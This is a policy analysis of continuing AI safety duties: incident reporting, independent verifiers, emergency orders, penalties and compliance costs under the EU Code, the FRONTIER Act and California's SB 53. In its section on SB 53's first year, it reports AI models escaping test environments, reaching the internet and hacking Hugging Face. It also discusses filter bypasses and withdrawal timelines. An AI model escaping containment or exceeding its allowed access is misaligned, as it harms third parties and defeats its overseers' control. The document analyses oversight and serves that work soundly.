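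The Code requires more detailed incident reporting than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the Code, a signatory's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. Signatories then send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A FRONTIER Act report would need only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could add items by regulation, but the bill as written does not require anyone to explain why the incident happened.

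The July bill would have replaced state rules on incident reporting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Lori Trahan arguing for "a single, clear national standard". Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, so a developer could have to meet federal, state and European deadlines for the same event. The simplest way to manage this is to send everyone a short report by the earliest deadline and correct it later. The July bill expressly lets developers amend their reports.

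### When a verifier withdraws its approval

Between its regular six-monthly reports, an IVO must send a supplemental report if new information, new abilities or changes to the model lead it to one of these conclusions:

- Its earlier finding that the developer's mitigation is acceptable no longer holds.
- The corrections it recommended would no longer be enough.
- Something the developer told the government after the last assessment is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

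Suppose that in March 2029 an IVO accepts a developer's protection against biological misuse, because skilled testers needed 40 hours to get past the filters. On Monday 4 June it finds a method on a public forum that works in ten minutes, and decides that its finding no longer holds. If everyone takes the full time, the bill produces this timetable:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 June | The IVO decides that its earlier finding no longer holds |
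| 3 | 7 June | If the risk is imminent, the IVO must by now have referred the matter to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 7 | 11 June | The IVO sends its supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 14 | 18 June | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | 25 June | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 28 | 2 July | The developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion |

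The government learns of the problem by 11 June and of the proposed remedy by 2 July. This procedure does not require the developer to restrict the model in the meantime. At ten million conversations a day, the model would handle 280 million in those four weeks.

The public might not learn what a supplemental report found. The bill requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report, but that clause doesn't mention supplemental ones. The favourable summary from March could therefore stay on the developer's website until the next regular report, which might not be due until September. Requiring the developer to mark the old summary as withdrawn would add almost no work.

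The IVO also controls when day 0 comes, because day 0 is when it "determines" that its finding has failed. An IVO that has strong evidence but keeps studying it isn't late. Once it has made that determination, missing a deadline is grounds for losing its licence, a penalty so severe that the Under Secretary may hesitate to impose it for a report that arrives three days late.

### Responses, from a better filter to an emergency order

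A developer can respond to a bad finding in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Fix the safeguards. Engineers block the attack and retrain the filter. A quick fix often stops only one wording of an attack, so testers should try many variations before anyone calls the problem solved.
2. Narrow access. The developer switches off a tool, stops customers from fine-tuning the model, or limits a dangerous subject to vetted users. This is fast and easy to reverse, so it suits the days when engineers are still working on a fix.
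3. Stop internal use. The company shuts down its own agents and cancels their passwords and access keys. Limits on customers do nothing about an agent that is changing the company's own code.
4. Withdraw the model. The developer switches it off for everyone and moves customers to an older one. Some customers will have built important services on the model, so the developer needs to have rehearsed the switch and checked that the older model doesn't have the same flaw.

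If these steps fail or the developer refuses to take them, the government can step in with an emergency order.

In the example, the developer should restrict detailed biology questions to vetted users as soon as it hears of the attack. It could lift the restriction once the new filter proves effective.

Choosing a response is easier before a crisis. The Code requires signatories to describe in their safety frameworks the safeguards they would need at each tier of risk, and it includes restricting or withdrawing the model among its remedies for unacceptable risk. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they respond to incidents. Neither text sets a time limit for acting. A useful framework would name the finding, the response, the number of hours allowed, and the person who can order the response without anyone else's approval.

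### What an emergency order requires

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan describes this as the basis for both emergency orders and compulsory referrals by IVOs. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the catastrophe can be far off. That reading avoids the difficulty with "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill, but a developer would surely ask a court for a stricter one. The literal reading is the better policy, because restricting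 the model may be useless by the time an attack is close.

The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary states in writing that there is no time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the hearing request.

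A final order requires a written finding with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using those methods must come first. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the current facts.

A slow department could run out of time to issue a final order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the decision comes on day 40, five days remain. If no final order is issued in that time, the department can't issue another provisional order for the same use unless the facts have materially changed, however dangerous it thinks the model is.

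The Secretary could issue a narrow order that bars particular customers, uses or means of access, or that restricts a model only while a named safeguard is missing. Unless otherwise stated, an order also covers fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model, and any later model trained largely on that model's outputs. Without that last rule, a developer could train a near-copy and release it under another name.

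Each order must include the criteria for ending it. The Secretary must rescind it, wholly or partly, once the developer meets those criteria or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days.

Until a final order exists, a developer can challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. A product that earns $50 million a day could lose $2.25 billion in sales over 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing a case wouldn't suspend the order. These limits are defensible in a real emergency, but less so when the bill requires publication only of final orders, not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy of each within three days.

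The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would end part of the informal control the White House has exercised since June, although officials could still cite other grounds. The SAFE AI Act would also create emergency orders, according to Hashim and colleagues.

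### The EU's power to restrict or recall

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to add safeguards when an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

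Under Article 93, the Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and its measures don't lapse after 90 days. This makes the article more useful than the American order for a slowly growing problem, such as a filter that weakens with every update. The American order would be faster in an emergency and would clearly cover development and internal use. Article 93's remedies of restriction, withdrawal and recall are for products on the market, so they offer little against a model that never leaves the company.

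### Why nobody can recall released weights

Withdrawing a model means no longer supplying it, and recalling it means getting back or disabling the copies people already have. The two are nearly the same if the model runs only on the developer's servers, because customers never had a copy.

A model's weights are an ordinary data file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes, and common compression methods reduce that to about 100, which fits on a portable drive. The model runs on general-purpose software that needs no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Every copy works as well as the original, and nobody can prove that all copies have been deleted.

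In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone put the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop them from spreading.

An emergency order could stop a developer from distributing more copies of a model. It would also bind anyone, perhaps a hosting company, who knows of the order and works with the developer to get around it. It would not bind an unconnected person who already has a copy. The remaining option is to protect the likely targets, for instance by patching the software flaws that the model can exploit or by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This is also the remaining option when weights are stolen, which is a good reason to report a theft before it has hurt anyone.

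### Penalties

| Rule | Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Not reporting an incident, or breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Breaking the reporting and framework duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Breaking the reporting or verification duties | $1 million per violation for each day |
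| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Breaking an emergency order | $10 million per violation for each day; for wilful violations, also a criminal fine and up to 10 years in prison |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models or ignoring a measure under Article 93 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalty clause, as Kodama and Chen quote it, covers only a "large frontier developer". A smaller company with a frontier model must also report incidents, but this clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

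Daily fines matter most when a company hides an incident. If there is a 10% chance that the authorities ever learn of it, the expected fine in California is at most $100,000, which is less than a large developer might lose if one customer heard the news. Under the July bill, an incident that stayed hidden for a year could bring a fine of $365 million, so the expected fine is up to $36.5 million.

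### How these duties can fail

Reporting deadlines that start on detection favour companies that monitor poorly. American rules on health data largely avoid this by counting a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Legislators could copy that wording into AI laws. Regulators can already measure the delay between an incident and its report, because both the Code and the July bill require the report to include the date of the incident.

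Reports also do little good if nobody analyses them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, points out that the July bill gives nearly all its duties to the new Under Secretary and never mentions CAISI. The post expresses little confidence in CAISI and doubt that a new office in the same department would do better. Five very large developers would send 20 summaries of internal risk a year, and their IVOs would send at least ten regular reports. A few competent people could read these, but judging whether the tests behind them were any good takes many more people.

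The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer, but the bill sets no deadline and doesn't require a reply. Reviewing reports from the public is optional, so a serious warning from an employee could go unread. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill dropped the whistleblower protections in the previous draft, so the employee would also be taking a risk by reporting. California's law protects some employees. Those who assess or manage risk can't be fired for taking evidence of a catastrophic danger to federal authorities.

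Fear of liability can stop a developer from looking for incidents. A company that finds one in its logs faces a reporting deadline, a written record that a plaintiff may later use in court, and perhaps an investigation, all of which it avoids if it never searches. The Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a little. The July bill keeps incident reports confidential, but its exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers only the IVO material, so developers may worry that their reports could become public.

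Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly reduce the fine for an incident that the developer found and reported promptly, and increase it for one that an outsider found first. The reduction should apply only to fines, so that victims can still sue.

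The last danger is that the threshold for action is too high for officials ever to reach. This could happen under the July bill if a court reads "imminent" strictly, because the bill has little between an emergency order and the exchange of letters that follows an IVO's bad finding. Congress could fill the gap by letting the Under Secretary order a specific safeguard or access limit whenever an IVO finds the mitigation unacceptable, and by giving the developer a quick appeal. In the June example, the government could then have restricted the biology questions on 11 June without claiming that an attack was about to happen.

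## How well such duties have worked and what they cost

California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, the EU has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026, and New York's law has yet to take effect. Most of the evidence therefore comes from California, and it is a much better guide to what developers publish than to what they do.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, explains the reasoning behind SB 53 to the officials who have to implement it. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the claims.

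Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They think California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect the state's early decisions to shape its approach for years, including how much detail it demands in safety frameworks and how it sorts incident reports.

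Checks on compliance have barely begun. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk but has no routine access to the tests behind them.

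Expert staff are also scarce. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Incident reporting failed its first major test when AI models escaped their test environments and none of the incidents triggered a duty to report in California. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.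 The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not something like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which didn't bypass anyone's security.

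The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced much broader recommendations on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. These recommendations need new legislation. Newsom has already signed two related laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verifiers (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The laws should increase the supply of verifiers, but the governor's office doesn't describe either as requiring developers to hire one.

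Illinois has now enacted its own law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the gaps in California's approach may soon matter in three states.

### Alleged breaches and the lack of fines

No fines under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models appear to be public so far. California's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders don't know how many reports the state has received.

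The main test of enforcement is a complaint about OpenAI. In May the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the published test reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges at least three breaches of the law this year.

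OpenAI says it is confident that it has complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment for loss of control, the risk the July escapes had just illustrated.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would not clear OpenAI, because a developer's report on a new model must also disclose the results of risk assessments made under its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The allegation looks strong, but only the Attorney General or a court can decide it. At $1 million per violation, three breaches would cost at most $3 million.

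An earlier dispute shows why precise wording helps. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reports that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous". Outsiders could check the missing tiers in minutes, but the February dispute depended on what OpenAI had meant.

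The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of developers not keeping commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its findings don't show how often developers keep their promises. But its complaints do reveal a bad incentive in SB 53. Unless the state sets a minimum, a developer can avoid fines by promising less. For example, nobody could accuse OpenAI of omitting tiers if it had never promised them.

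### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

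| Part of the framework | Median | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk, including continuous monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

Under the study's standard for monitoring, developers should keep checking whether safeguards work throughout a model's life, since attackers find new methods even when the model stays the same, and should compare the results with limits set in advance. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and monitoring can't show that a developer has exceeded a limit if the limit is only a word like "severe". Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had listed yet.

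Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, but it is unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores involve judgment and measure only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework may still test carefully. But SB 53 makes the written frameworks enforceable, so a low score means California has little to enforce.

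The scores are already out of date for at least two companies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the fixed compute threshold that triggered tests, and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May. According to Constantin, OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of the July escape. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear reason. They recommend change logs, without which outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

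### Late studies of approved medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration often approves a medicine on condition that the company keeps studying it, but companies often finish these studies late. In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 614 such studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, the companies had completed a little over half and had not started about a fifth.

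The FDA's accelerated approvals are a closer parallel, because they let a company sell a medicine before proving that it benefits patients. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of these approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date.

Even a completed study may not lead to quick action. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress responded to such delays by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

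AI regulators could copy that reform by requiring a developer's monitoring system to be running, and to have caught planted test cases, before the first customer gets access. Developers have the strongest reason to build good monitoring while the release still depends on it.

### Fleet-wide corrections in aviation

Aviation regulators require defect reports and can order corrections to every aircraft of a type. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally report certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues several hundred airworthiness directives a year, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day.

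The earlier MAX crashes show that good reporting is not enough to prevent accidents. A Lion Air MAX 8 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. Investigators had found the fault before the second crash and the FAA had the power to act, but its threshold for using that power was too high.

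Neither the pharmaceutical industry nor aviation is a close match for AI. A medicine stays the same and an aircraft type keeps flying for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. A five-year study of a model would finish long after most customers had stopped using it. The FAA also knows where each registered aircraft is, while nobody can trace every copy of a model's released weights.

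The deeper difference is that AI regulators have less evidence to learn from. Aviation rules draw on more than a century of accidents, and drug regulators can count side effects across millions of patients. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and has not caused a catastrophe so far, so regulators can't estimate the rate of catastrophes by counting them. They have to learn from near misses, but neither the EU Code nor California's law requires a separate report on each one.

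### What the duties cost

The duties in force have probably cost developers little so far. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Developers that already disclose the required information in their test reports can use those reports to comply with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

A full set of continuing duties would cost more. The table gives a rough estimate for a company that barely qualifies as a very large developer under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. On average, such a company takes in about $1.7 billion a year and spends $3.3 billion on AI. The staffing figures and salaries are assumptions, not data from developers.

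| Task | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 22 people at $500,000, half running evaluations of six models and half building new tests | $11 million |
| Reviewing flagged conversations | 83 people at $100,000, enough for 100 million conversations a day | $8 million |
| Running the filters | 1% of the $1 billion spent on serving customers | $10 million |
| Reports and legal work | 10 people at $400,000 | $4 million |
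| Independent verifier | 15 people at $300,000, doubled for computing and profit | $9 million |
| Total | | $42 million |

That is 2.5% of revenue or 1.3% of AI spending. This figure excludes laboratory studies with novices, which cost far more than tests a computer can score.

The cost of the filters is the most uncertain item. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first filters against universal jailbreaks increased the compute needed to run a model by 23.7%. A year later it reported an increase of about 1% for a newer version. With the first version, filtering would cost the company in the table $237 million and raise the total to 16% of revenue, so better engineering can save more than a weaker law would.

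Delay can cost more than everything in the table. If a new model would add $1 billion a year to revenue, each month of delay costs about $83 million. Rules that require a finished test or an approval before each release or update can cause this delay. Retesting and monitoring a model already in use do not, since customers can keep using it in the meantime.

Companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, as Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues at GovAI (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, so at least the British delays must have causes other than safety duties, such as data protection law or a company's own priorities.

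### Paperwork

Critics of these duties fear that developers will write documents rather than make their systems safer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 yields only a "disclosure of intentions", whereas its own principles call for demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. An analysis by the California State Assembly also noted that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures.

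A published promise gives outsiders something to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators can go back to the written record if a claim later proves false. It accepts that a developer could still understate its risks if no outsider can check its reports.

The OpenAI case supports both sides. The Midas Project could complain only because the law had required OpenAI to publish its rules, but no official appears to have acted on the complaint. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defence of SB 53 as a first law, but a much weaker one of leaving it unchanged now that several models have broken out of their test environments.

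### Large firms

Many of the costs are fixed. Testing, reporting and the verifier cost $24 million in the estimate, which is 1.4% of revenue for the company in the table but only 0.12% for one with annual revenue of $20 billion.

Testing and reporting alone would cost a company in the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act $15 million, which is less than 5% of the $333 million a year it must spend on AI, at minimum, to be in that tier. Such a company may have only $17 million in annual revenue, and the $15 million would take nearly all of it, but spending is the fairer measure for a young company funded by investors.

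Legislators have mostly answered this objection by exempting small developers, but that leaves a gap. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, states in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. Newsom's proposal for baseline standards that cover all AI companies would close the gap, but it would also make the complaint about fixed costs much stronger. The state could reduce the burden by providing free tests and a standard report form.

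### Secrets

Reports on a model's weaknesses would help attackers and competitors. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

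Anonymity offers little protection when there are about five frontier developers. Anyone who read about "an attack on a model-sharing platform" would have known which company it was. An office that holds every developer's incident reports is also an attractive target for spies. Inspectors can reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive test results at the developer's premises and keeping only a cryptographic hash of each file.

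### Duplication

A developer may have to report on the same model to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. But the duties overlap a good deal, and one piece of work can often serve several authorities. For example, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both SB 53 and the EU Code. The study on internal deployments suggests that developers could base public disclosures on redacted versions of the confidential quarterly reports that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require.

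Incident reports are also short. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). An engineer could write that in an hour, though the investigation may take weeks. Different deadlines and definitions cause more trouble than repeated forms, and a common definition of an incident would help most.

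The company itself created the duplication behind the OpenAI complaint by keeping one framework for its safety decisions and another for regulators. It then published results under only the first. Developers can avoid this by using one set of tests and limits for both purposes.

### A checklist for a continuing duty

An inspector can judge compliance with most continuing duties from ten records, many of which a careful developer will already have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on incident triage, model reporting and the approval of changes to the framework. The records should be written at the time of the events they describe.

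| What the developer must show | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|
| It knew which models the duty covered | A running total of training compute for each model, with copies of any notices to the authorities |
| It retested on schedule and after every trigger | A log of changes to models, tools and access, matched with dated test reports |
| It tested every risk it had promised to test | A published result or tier for each risk in its framework |
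| The tests were demanding | Full transcripts of every run, with the model version, safeguards, token budget and hours of elicitation |
| It set its limits before seeing the results | A dated copy of the limits, or its hash, held by an outside party |
| Monitoring covered public and internal use | An inventory of all logs, checked against computing records, with the share reviewed |
| Monitoring worked | The number of planted cases it caught and the time it took to catch them |
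| It reported incidents on time | The first internal message that raised the suspicion, and the authority's receipt |
| It corrected what it found | The order to restrict or repair the model, the time it took effect, and a retest by someone who did not build the fix |
| It did not quietly weaken its promises | Every past version of the framework, with a reason for each change |
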